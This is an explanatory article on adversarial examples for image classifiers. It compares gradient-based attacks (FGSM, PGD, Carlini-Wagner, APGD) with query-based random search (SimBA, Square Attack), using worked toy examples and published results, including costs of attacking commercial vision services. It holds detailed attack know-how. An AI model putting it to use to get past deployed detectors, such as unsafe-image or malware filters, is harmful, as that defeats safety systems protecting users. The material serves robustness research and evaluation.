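# Adversarial examples built by repeated small perturbations compared with gradient-based attacks

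## Classifiers, target categories and what an attacker can observe

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, that someone has altered within a stated limit so that a classifier gives a wrong answer or one the attacker chose. For example, a classifier may label an altered photograph of a school bus an ostrich, although a person still sees the bus. An attacker who can look inside the model can calculate the gradient, a list of numbers measuring how strongly each pixel affects the output, and use it to decide how to change the pixels. An attacker who can only run the model can try small changes and keep the ones that help. Both methods can produce the same kind of picture, but it is not obvious whether trial and selection is just a slower way of following the gradient.

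For images, gradient-based attacks came first. Many papers date the field from 2014, but Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date it from 2004, when work on spam filters showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get an email past a linear classifier. Two groups independently developed gradient-based attacks in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013 but was posted later, wanted to get malware past detectors. Against a linear detector of malicious PDF files, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were studying what deep networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change that would flip an image's label. They expected the object or its background to change, but the changes they found were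 almost invisible. They coined the term "adversarial examples". A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed these examples to the nearly linear behaviour of networks and introduced the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient. Around the same time, other researchers were using evolutionary methods to produce "fooling images".

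### From pixels to a label

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write a grey picture of $h$ by $w$ pixels as a vector $x$ with $hw$ entries, each between 0 and 1. A colour picture has three times as many. The network turns this vector into one raw number per category, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$, and a last function, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

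$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The label is the category with the highest number. "Score" can mean either the logit or the probability.

Suppose a classifier gives a picture logits of 2 for cat, 1 for fox and 0 for dog. The softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the label is cat. An attacker who wants the label "fox" cares about the margin, which is the target category's score minus the highest other score. Here it is −1 in logits and about −0.42 in probabilities. The two margins always have the same sign because the softmax keeps the categories in the same order. An attacker who sees only probabilities can also recover the logit margin, since the logarithm of $p_{\text{fox}}/p_{\text{cat}}$ equals $z_{\text{fox}} - z_{\text{cat}}$ (unless the service rounds small probabilities to zero).

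### What the attack has to achieve

A targeted attack seeks one chosen category. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong one, so it can head for whichever wrong category happens to be closest. With two categories there is no difference; with the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, there is a large one. The choice of target matters too. Carlini and Wagner test their attacks with a randomly drawn target, with the easiest wrong category for each image and with the hardest, and a success rate for targeted attacks means little until one knows which of these it describes. (Older security papers can confuse here. Biggio and Roli use "targeted" for an attack on a particular victim or sample, and call the search for a chosen category "error-specific".)

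Write $s_k(x')$ for the score of category $k$ on the altered picture $x'$, and $t$ for the target. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{x'} \; \Big[ s_t(x') - \max_{k \neq t} s_k(x') \Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\| \leq \epsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^n.$$

The attack succeeds once the margin, the term in brackets, is positive. The first constraint is the perturbation budget, the largest total change the attacker is allowed. The second keeps every pixel value within the valid range for an image. For the untargeted version, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) reduces the difference between the true category's score and the highest other score until another category scores higher than the true one.

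The margin measures the attacker's progress better than the target's score alone, because a change can raise the target's score and still leave the attacker further from success. For example, if a change lifts fox, the target, from 1 to 1.5 but lifts cat from 2 to 3, fox falls further behind cat.

Another way to state the problem is to fix the label and ask for the smallest change that reaches it, as Szegedy and colleagues did. Biggio and colleagues instead fixed the allowed distance and pushed the classifier's confidence as far as possible, reasoning that a defender can stop an input just across the boundary by shifting the threshold slightly. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give both as common definitions of robustness, one as the worst loss within an allowed distance and the other as the average distance to the nearest adversarial example.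 Fixing the distance makes attacks easier to compare because every method has the same limit.

### Measuring the change

The size of a change depends on the norm, the rule for turning many pixel changes into one number. The $\ell_0$ norm counts the pixels that changed. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Two alterations of a four-pixel picture show how much these norms can differ.

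| Change to the four pixels | $\ell_0$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The change that touches all four pixels and the one that touches only two are equally large in $\ell_2$ norm. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 permits only the first, and an $\ell_0$ budget of 2 permits only the second. The norm therefore largely determines what an attack looks like, since an $\ell_\infty$ budget tends to produce a faint pattern over the whole image, while an $\ell_0$ budget tends to produce a few conspicuous dots.

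Most digital images store each pixel value as one of 256 levels, so one step is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03 allows seven steps per pixel. Some attacks need only one step. Carlini and Wagner got Inception v3, a widely used ImageNet classifier, to mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

No norm matches human perception exactly, and real attackers may not care whether their changes are small. A malware author, for example, needs the altered file to keep working but doesn't need it to resemble the original. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets are a highly limited model of real threats. They still defend these budgets because they are precise and because a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions. However, a model that withstands small changes may still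 fail in those conditions.

### The input gradient

A pixel's slope is the change in the margin divided by the change in the pixel's brightness, when that change is very small. If the slope is 2, brightening the pixel by 0.001 raises the margin by about 0.002. If the slope is −2, the attacker has to darken the pixel to raise the margin. The input gradient is the vector of these slopes, one per input value, and it points in the direction that raises the margin most for a given, very small $\ell_2$ distance. An attacker can also use the gradient of a loss, which is any number that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal.

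Anyone who has the network's weights can get every slope at once by backpropagation, which works backward through the layers from the output to the pixels. The slopes hold only near the current picture, so a careful attacker computes them again after each step. Linear classifiers are the exception. Biggio and colleagues note that when the output is $w \cdot x + b$, with a fixed weight for each input feature, the gradient is $w$ everywhere.

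### Weights, scores or only a label

What an attacker can do depends on what they can observe about the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute the true gradient. An attacker with only score access can submit any picture and see the score for each category, but has to infer from those scores how to change the picture. A label-only attacker sees just the top category, which most small changes leave the same. The US standards agency NIST (2025) groups score and label access together as "black-box" and uses "gray-box" for partial knowledge, such as knowing a network's architecture but not its weights.

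Researchers test defences with white-box access, even though an outsider attacking a commercial service usually lacks it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, a 2025 position paper, explains that white-box access allows the strongest attacks and therefore the most accurate measure of robustness. Carlini and colleagues add an old rule from cryptography, that a defender should assume the adversary knows how the system works.

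Commercial services differ in how much of a classifier's output they reveal. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) give examples from the time: Clarifai's detector of unsafe images returned a probability, Google Cloud Vision returned confidence scores for only the top few categories, and Google Photos returned labels without scores. They ran targeted attacks on Inception v3 with random targets and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, giving the attacker less information at each stage.

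| What each query returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all categories | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The last row is based on 100 images and the others on 1,000, but sampling error does not explain a gap of more than two hundredfold. A query is one run of the model on one input. Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries beyond a free allowance. At that rate, the median attack with full probabilities would cost about $28, and the median label-only attack about $6,500.

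An attacker can also avoid most queries by training a substitute model, attacking it with gradients and hoping the result transfers to the original model. Ilyas and colleagues point out that targeted attacks often fail to transfer.

### Counting successes and queries

The success rate is the share of attempts that produce an adversarial example within the budget. Ilyas and colleagues count a targeted attempt as a failure if the model assigns the picture to any category other than the target, even if that category is also wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. If a model gets 90 of 100 test images right and an untargeted attack makes it misclassify 60 of those 90, the success rate is 67% and the robust accuracy is 30%. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy over a range of budgets, since the accuracy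 of a model that does better on clean images may fall sharply at a smaller budget.

Robust accuracy measured this way is only an upper bound, because an attack can fail on an image even when an adversarial example exists, and a stronger attack might find it. Random testing can also miss rare faults. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials.

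Query counts only make sense alongside success rates. Andriushchenko and colleagues follow the common practice of averaging queries over successful attacks, and by that measure a method that fails on hard images can appear to need few queries. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines the attacker's task as finding an adversarial example within the perturbation budget using no more than $n$ queries.

### Two meanings of "gradient-free"

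In the broad sense, a gradient-free attack is any attack that never computes the true gradient. The term covers two quite different procedures, and *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) both distinguish between them.

Random search, or hill climbing, repeatedly proposes a random change, queries the model and keeps the change only if the objective improves. Gradient estimation queries several slightly shifted copies of the picture, uses the differences in score to approximate the gradient, and then takes a step along it as a white-box attacker would. The estimate also uses shifts that lower the margin, which random search would discard.

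Terminology varies between papers. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) uses "gradient-free" only for search methods and counts attacks that estimate gradients as "gradient-based". Its remark that recent gradient-free attacks beat gradient-based ones therefore compares two kinds of black-box attack, and does not mean that search beats an attacker who has the model's weights. The distinction between search and estimation also matters in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues warn that gradient masking, where a model's gradients are absent or unhelpful although adversarial examples exist, can defeat gradient estimators as well as white-box attacks.

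Random search also differs from adding random noise, because it succeeds only by selecting which random changes to keep. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them (a standard deviation of 1, on pixels from 0 to 1), and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 by the same measure reduced accuracy to zero.

### A toy classifier

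A linear model is simple enough to attack by hand. Let the input be a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, so 10,000 numbers, and let the target's margin be

$$m(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

which means multiplying each pixel by its weight, adding up the products and adding a constant $b$. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The constant is such that the unaltered picture has a margin of −2. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.03 in either direction, an $\ell_\infty$ budget, and wins when the margin rises above zero. Let every pixel start between 0.03 and 0.97, so that the limits at 0 and 1 never get in the way.

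An attacker who knows the weights can read off the sign for each pixel. An attacker with scores sees $m(x)$ after every query, and a label-only attacker learns only whether $m(x)$ has passed zero. The gradient is $w$ everywhere, so it stays the same as the picture changes. In real networks the gradient does change, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that these networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

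## Attacks that compute the gradient

### One targeted step

The picture from the earlier example has logits of 2 for cat, 1 for fox and 0 for dog, and an attacker who has the network's weights wants the label "fox". The attacker first runs the picture through the network, which gives fox a probability of 0.24, and turns the output into a loss, usually cross-entropy. In a targeted attack, this is the negative logarithm of the target's probability, $-\log p_t$. Here it is 1.41, and it would fall to zero if fox's probability reached 1.

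Backpropagation then computes how the loss changes with each pixel. It starts from the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit, which is the category's probability, minus 1 for the target. This gives 0.67 for cat, −0.76 for fox and 0.09 for dog. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the cat logit at a rate of 1 and the fox logit at a rate of 3, and does not change the dog logit. The loss then changes at a rate of 0.67 × 1 − 0.76 × 3, or about −1.6, so the attacker brightens that pixel to lower the loss.

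The gradient gives a slope for every pixel, so the attacker can change them all at once. The best direction depends on the norm, and *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) gives the standard choices: the sign of each slope for an $\ell_\infty$ budget, and the gradient divided by its length for an $\ell_2$ budget. An $\ell_\infty$ budget limits each pixel separately, so even a pixel with a tiny slope should change as much as the others. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the combined change across all pixels, so those with steeper slopes should change more.

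Projection comes last and moves the picture back inside the budget if the step has taken it outside. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03, a pixel that began at 0.50 and has reached 0.54 goes back to 0.53. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the attacker scales down the whole change by a single factor so that it fits. The attacker also sets pixel values below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1.

### The fast gradient sign method

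The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) spends the whole budget in one step. In its targeted form it is

$$x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, t)\big),$$

where $L(x,t)$ is the loss for target $t$. The untargeted original has a plus sign and uses the loss for the true category, because the attacker then wants that loss to rise.

On the toy classifier, the attacker brightens every pixel with a weight of +0.01 by 0.03 and darkens every pixel with a weight of −0.01 by the same amount. Each pixel adds 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003 to the margin, and 10,000 of them add 3. The margin goes from −2 to +1 after one gradient computation. No other change within the budget does better, since every pixel already contributes as much as it can. Any budget above 0.02 would have been enough to make the margin positive. Random noise of ±0.03 per pixel typically moves the margin by only about 0.03, because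 the contributions mostly cancel.

FGSM is also exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two categories. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On deep networks the method is only an approximation, but the same budget still made a network misclassify 89.4% of altered digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both attacks were untargeted, though, and the budget was a quarter of the full range from black to white.

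### Repeating the step on a curved loss

When the slopes change along the way, a single step can fail, and two pixels are enough to show how. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to the pixels as fractions of the budget, so that each lies between −1 and 1, and let the target's margin be

$$m = -0.5 + a + 0.2b - ab.$$

Initially, the slopes are 1 for $a$ and 0.2 for $b$. Both are positive, so FGSM moves to $a = b = 1$, where the margin is −0.3 and the attack fails. If the attacker instead takes steps of a quarter of the budget, the first step reaches $a = b = 0.25$. There the slope for $b$ is 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, so the attacker starts decreasing $b$. After the third step, $a = 0.75$, $b = -0.25$, and the margin is 0.39.

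Projected gradient descent (PGD) is this procedure with a projection after every step:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, t)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection. Kurakin and colleagues had already proposed taking several small sign steps instead of one large one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test and the basis of adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated during training. They found some adversarial changes that point partly against the gradient at the original picture, which a single gradient step would never reach.

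The benefit of iterating a gradient attack varies widely between networks. For each correctly classified image, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, compared three drops in the true category's lead over its nearest competitor: the drop predicted from the gradient, the actual drop after one full step, and the actual drop after many steps. In a linear model all three are equal. They tested 42 pretrained image encoders, each with a linear classifier on top, on 994 ImageNet photographs with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25. For ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, 60.1% of the images were still classified correctly after a 10-step attack, but only 8.4% after 200 steps. The same increase in steps lowered this share by only 2 percentage points for DINO ViT-S/16, another transformer, and by at least 20 points for 17 of the 42 encoders.

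The extra gain from iterating came mostly from changing direction after the first gradient step. Across 600 saved attacks, this extra gain had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the part of the gain at right angles to that first step. A model's survival rate after 10 steps had essentially no correlation with how much further it would fall by 200 steps, so a 10-step attack can make a fragile model look as robust as a strong one. Going from 10 to 200 steps increased the compute from about 2 to 41 GPU-hours.

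Four models built to be robust lost no accuracy when the attack increased from 10 to 200 steps. This was mainly because their initial margins were much larger relative to the gradient, so a bigger budget might still have shown a difference.

### Choosing the objective

Cross-entropy depends on only one category's probability, so it can improve while the margin gets worse, just as the target's score can. The same mismatch occurs in untargeted attacks, where the attacker tries to raise the true category's loss. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, report two attempts on one image. The first reduced the true category's probability to 30%, for a loss of 1.196, but failed because no other category exceeded 20%. The second left the true category at 35%, for a lower loss of 1.057, but succeeded because another category reached 57%. They estimate that PGD fails in this way on 1.5% to 3% of images.

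An attacker can avoid the problem by following the margin itself. Carlini and Wagner build it into an attack that looks for the smallest sufficient change $\delta$:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The function $f$ is the negative of the target's logit margin, with a floor at $-\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ stops decreasing once the fox logit equals the cat logit. With a larger $\kappa$, the attack aims for a more confident mistake. The constant $c$ sets the balance between fooling the network and keeping the change small. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest $c$ that works is best, and they locate it by binary search. They keep each pixel between 0 and 1 by writing it as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$ and optimising $w$ without constraints.

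This search is thorough but slow. To compare objectives, they ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per image. On MNIST with random targets, attacks using the logit margin always succeeded. Attacks using the same margin computed from probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time, even though the two margins always have the same sign. Attacks using cross-entropy also always succeeded but needed larger changes, with an average $\ell_2$ distance of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the logit margin.

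Their explanation is that the target's logit rises almost in a straight line from the original picture to the adversarial one, so its probability follows an S-curve, flat at first and steep later. For an objective based on that probability, the slope was about one millionth near the original picture and one half at the nearest adversarial example. A $c$ large enough to start the attack moving is therefore far too large by the time it nears the adversarial example.

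This gradient attack also involves some trial and selection at the end. Rounding the pixels to 256 levels can stop a very small perturbation from working. When that happened, Carlini and Wagner greedily changed one pixel value at a time until the attack worked again, and this repair never failed.

Logit margins have a weakness too, which is that they depend on scale. Multiplying every logit by ten changes no label, but it makes the margin ten times larger and pushes the probabilities toward 0 and 1, where the untargeted cross-entropy gradient can round to zero. To remove the effect of scale, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, divide the gap between two logits by another difference of logits. For a true category $y$ and target $t$ their loss, which the attacker maximises, is

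$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ is the largest logit, $z_{(3)}$ the third largest and so on. They call it the difference of logits ratio, or DLR.

No single objective works best in every setting. Liu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-34 trained with MART, a variant of adversarial training, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, PGD with cross-entropy succeeded on 48.5% of images and the Carlini-Wagner attack on 53.7%. Under an $\ell_2$ budget the order reversed, with 60.4% for PGD and 48.6% for Carlini-Wagner. Their own method, which succeeded on 54.4% under $\ell_\infty$ and 68.0% under $\ell_2$, first lowers the true category's probability and then lowers those of the runners-up one after another, which leaves more probability for the leading wrong category.

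### Step size, restarts and APGD

Steps that are too small can leave part of the budget unused, as when ten steps of a twentieth of the budget cover only half of it. Very large steps jump back and forth across the best point. Common step sizes are a quarter or a tenth of the budget. Croce and Hein found that with nearly any fixed step size, the loss stops improving after a few iterations, so the number of iterations is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

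PGD can also get stuck at a point where every small move weakens the attack, although a better point exists elsewhere in the budget. The usual remedy is to run the attack several times from random points inside the budget and keep the best result. This doesn't help on the toy classifier, because every start leads to the same corner. On real networks, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The end points were far apart, with changes at nearly right angles to each other, but their losses were very similar. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better points than PGD.

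If so, restarts should add little, and the later evidence is mixed. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports higher success rates on vision transformers with three random starts per image. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that restarts help most against models trained for robustness, because they explore more of the space. These findings are compatible with similar losses, since a small difference in loss can decide the label of an image close to the boundary. But restarts do not make up for too few steps. Huang and colleagues used five starts at each of two step sizes even in their 10-step attack, which still missed most of the weakness of ViT-B/16.

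Croce and Hein introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which chooses the step size during the attack and leaves the user to choose only the number of iterations. It starts with a step of twice the budget, large enough to cross the whole allowed range. With 100 iterations, it checks progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last check improved the objective, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best result has not improved since. After halving, it returns to the best point so far. Each move also keeps a quarter of the previous one, as momentum.

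Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD on 43 models trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness. The table gives average robust accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The PGD column shows the fixed-step version of PGD that was most often the strongest.

| Objective | PGD with momentum | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

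Switching from cross-entropy to either of the other objectives gained 4 to 5.5 points, while switching from PGD to APGD gained 1 or 2. The objective therefore mattered more than the step-size rule on these models. APGD needs enough iterations to explore, and Liu and colleagues found it weak with 20 or fewer. Croce and Hein later combined APGD with other attacks in an ensemble called AutoAttack.

### The linear explanation and its limits

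Goodfellow and colleagues use the arithmetic of the toy classifier to explain why such small changes work. If a linear model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by $\epsilon m n$. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels even when each pixel's change stays the same. The output moves by 3 for the toy's 10,000 pixels, but by only 0.03 for 100 pixels with weights of the same average size. They argue that deep networks behave in much the same way because designers favour nearly linear components, which are easy to train.

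In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) object that the model's ordinary output also grows with the number of pixels, so the attack's effect does not grow relative to that output. (My comparison of 10,000 pixels with 100 would not show this growth if both started from a margin of −2.) They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each size. Fooling either classifier on 99% of digits took about the same change per pixel.

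That experiment stretches the pattern of weights along with the image. If the extra pixels instead had weights unrelated to the image, their contributions to the ordinary output would partly cancel, while the contributions from the attacker's changes would still add up. So whether the number of pixels matters depends on the data.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier that had no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was all black in one category and all white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise, and the only way to change its answer was to turn the right half from black to white, which a person would also see as a change of category. Their own explanation is that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between categories tilts so that it lies close to the images. Real images vary a lot in some directions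 and very little in others, and the boundary can tilt along the directions with little variation without losing accuracy.

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the assumption of linearity. Many networks consist of exactly linear pieces joined together, and their method finds every piece that a straight line crosses. The line between an image and its FGSM version crossed many pieces, usually more than a line in a random direction did, whereas both images would lie on the same piece if the linear explanation held strictly. The gradient along this line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained for robustness had up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance.

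This rules out the strict version of the explanation, but a weaker version is still possible. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rose in a nearly straight line, with a correlation above 0.9, and this does not contradict the 250% figure. A gradient has one entry per pixel, and most of those entries can change while the slope along one line stays fairly steady. FGSM needs only enough total progress along its line. PGD exploits the changes in the other entries by computing the gradient again.

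### Following PGD step by step

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded what happens at each step of a PGD attack. Durgule trained three models on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, using a network with two convolutional layers. One was trained normally and two adversarially, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The attack was untargeted and took 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget. To measure robust accuracy, Durgule ran it from three random starts on all 10,000 test images and kept the worst result for each image.

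| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Attack budget 0.1 | Attack budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

To record the attacks step by step, Durgule followed one random start on each of 3,000 correctly classified images per model, and mainly reports the attacks with a budget of 0.1. The loss rose quickly on the ordinary model and much more slowly on the other two, where it ended at similar averages of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, since these two models differ by 60 points in accuracy. But that gap appears only at a budget of 0.2. The loss curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the two accuracies are also close, so one would expect similar curves.

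Durgule also recorded the step at which each image was first misclassified, and argues that this separates the models best. The ordinary model mostly failed at the first step. Of the images that the model trained at 0.1 got wrong, some were misclassified early and others only after many steps. The model trained at 0.2 still classified most images correctly after all 20 steps. The same caution applies here, because the accuracies in the table imply that about 85% and 89% of correctly classified images stay correctly classified on the two adversarially trained models at this budget.

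The models differed much more in how the gradient's direction changed between steps. Durgule measured the cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At the first step, it averaged 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the model trained at 0.2. The gradient on the second model therefore kept little of its direction after a single step, even though the two models were almost equally hard to attack at that budget.

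## Random search that keeps each small change that helps

### Why one random jump fails

An attacker who sees only scores cannot calculate the gradient, and the simplest alternative is to change the picture at random. This almost never works on the toy classifier. Moving every pixel by the full 0.03, up or down at random, shifts the margin with a standard deviation of only 0.03, and the attacker needs a shift of 2, which is about 67 standard deviations. At least 8,334 of the 10,000 pixels would have to move in the direction that helps the attack, and the chance of that is below one in 10<sup>900</sup>.

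Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much worse a random direction is than the best one. Let $r^*$ be the smallest change that alters the label. In a random direction, the label of a picture with $n$ input values changes only at a distance of about

$$\|r_{\text{random}}\|_2 \approx \sqrt{n}\,\|r^*\|_2.$$

When the number of dimensions $n$ is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, and typically only $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length lies along the gradient. A random pattern must therefore be about $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as a change along the gradient to have the same effect. On the toy classifier, the smallest sufficient change is 0.02 per pixel, an $\ell_2$ distance of 2. A random pattern would need a distance of about 200, or 2 per pixel, which is twice the range from black to white. For an ImageNet photograph,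 $\sqrt{n}$ is about 400.

The result holds for linear classifiers, and for networks if the boundary between each pair of categories is flat enough near the picture. Fawzi and colleagues also extend it to an attacker who finds the best combination of $r$ random directions. The factor then falls to $\sqrt{n/r}$, so with 1% as many directions as input values, the attacker needs a change only 10 times the size of the smallest one. They tested this on four networks with 1,000 images each, using between a quarter and a hundredth as many directions as input values. The average distances were within 10% of the formula's predictions.

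Random directions are useful to an attacker who can choose how to combine them. Random search, which Rastrigin introduced in 1963, tries one random change at a time and keeps it only if it helps. When the changes are small, about half of them help, and keeping only those makes the gains add up instead of cancelling.

### SimBA: one direction at a time

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, turned this idea into an attack of fewer than 20 lines of code, called SimBA. It uses a list of directions that are all at right angles to one another. In the simplest version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. A round has four steps:

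1. Pick a random direction from the list that the attack has not yet used.
2. Add a small step in that direction and query the model. If the objective improves, keep the change and go to the next round.
3. Otherwise, subtract the step instead and query again. If that improves the objective, keep it.
4. If neither helps, leave the picture as it was.

The search tries to raise the probability of the target category in a targeted attack and to lower the probability of the true category in an untargeted attack.

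On the toy classifier, each step changes one pixel by 0.03. Half the time, adding 0.03 works and the step takes one query. Otherwise, subtracting it works and the step takes two, so the average is 1.5 queries per pixel. Each pixel gains 0.0003, so the attacker has to change about 6,700 pixels, which takes about 10,000 queries. FGSM, which uses the model's weights, needed only one gradient.

Guo and colleagues measured almost the same rate on real networks, 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update. One of the two trials always helps on a linear model unless the slope is zero, but on a ResNet-50 one of them helped for only 73% of pixel directions, probably because the slope can change within a single step. When they tried smooth wave patterns that spread over the whole picture (the low frequencies of the discrete cosine transform), one of the two trials helped for 98% of directions, and each step typically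 gained more.

Using directions at right angles makes the total change easy to predict. By Pythagoras, after $T$ kept steps of size $\alpha$ the $\ell_2$ distance is

$$\|\delta_T\|_2 = \sqrt{T}\,\alpha.$$

Guo and colleagues used a step size of 0.2, so 100 kept steps give a distance of 2. Halving the step size allows four times as many kept steps within the same distance.

They attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with random targets for the targeted attacks. The attacks had no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, so that size matters as well as the number of queries.

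| Attack | Directions | Success rate | Median queries | Average queries | Average $\ell_2$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Pixels | 98.6% | 944 | 1,665 | 3.98 |
| Untargeted | Waves | 97.8% | 582 | 1,283 | 3.06 |
| Targeted | Pixels | 100% | 7,038 | 7,899 | 9.53 |
| Targeted | Waves | 96.5% | 4,854 | 8,824 | 7.04 |

Targeted attacks took seven to eight times as many queries as untargeted ones on the median image. The wave patterns saved queries on most images, but they raised the average in targeted attacks because a few images needed far more queries. Restricting the search directions therefore speeds up the typical attack but can make some images much harder or impossible to attack.

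SimBA also worked on a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision. Guo and colleagues counted an attack as a success if it removed the top three labels, and SimBA succeeded on about 70% of 50 images within 5,000 queries. Queries cost $1.50 per thousand at the time, so each image cost at most $7.50.

### Changing blocks of pixels together

Changing one pixel per trial is slow because each trial reveals the sign of only one weight. Suppose the toy classifier's weights share a sign within each block of 10 by 10 neighbouring pixels, and the attacker knows where the blocks are. Moving a block by 0.03 in the right direction then gains 100 × 0.0003 = 0.03. The attacker needs to move 67 blocks, which takes about 100 queries at 1.5 queries per block, instead of 10,000.

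If the signs within a block are unrelated, the same method fails because most of the 100 small shifts cancel. The better of the two trials then gains only about 0.0024 on average, so after all 100 blocks the attacker has gained about 0.24 and the margin is still around −1.76. Block search therefore depends on neighbouring pixels having similar slopes, which they often do over small patches in image classifiers.

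### Square Attack

Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, takes advantage of this pattern without needing to know where the patches are. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, it works as follows:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position and draw a random sign for each colour channel. Set every pixel in the square to its original value plus or minus $\epsilon$, and cut off any value below 0 or above 1.
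3. Query the model. Keep the new picture if its margin is better than the best so far, and otherwise return to the previous picture.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the attack succeeds or reaches its query limit.

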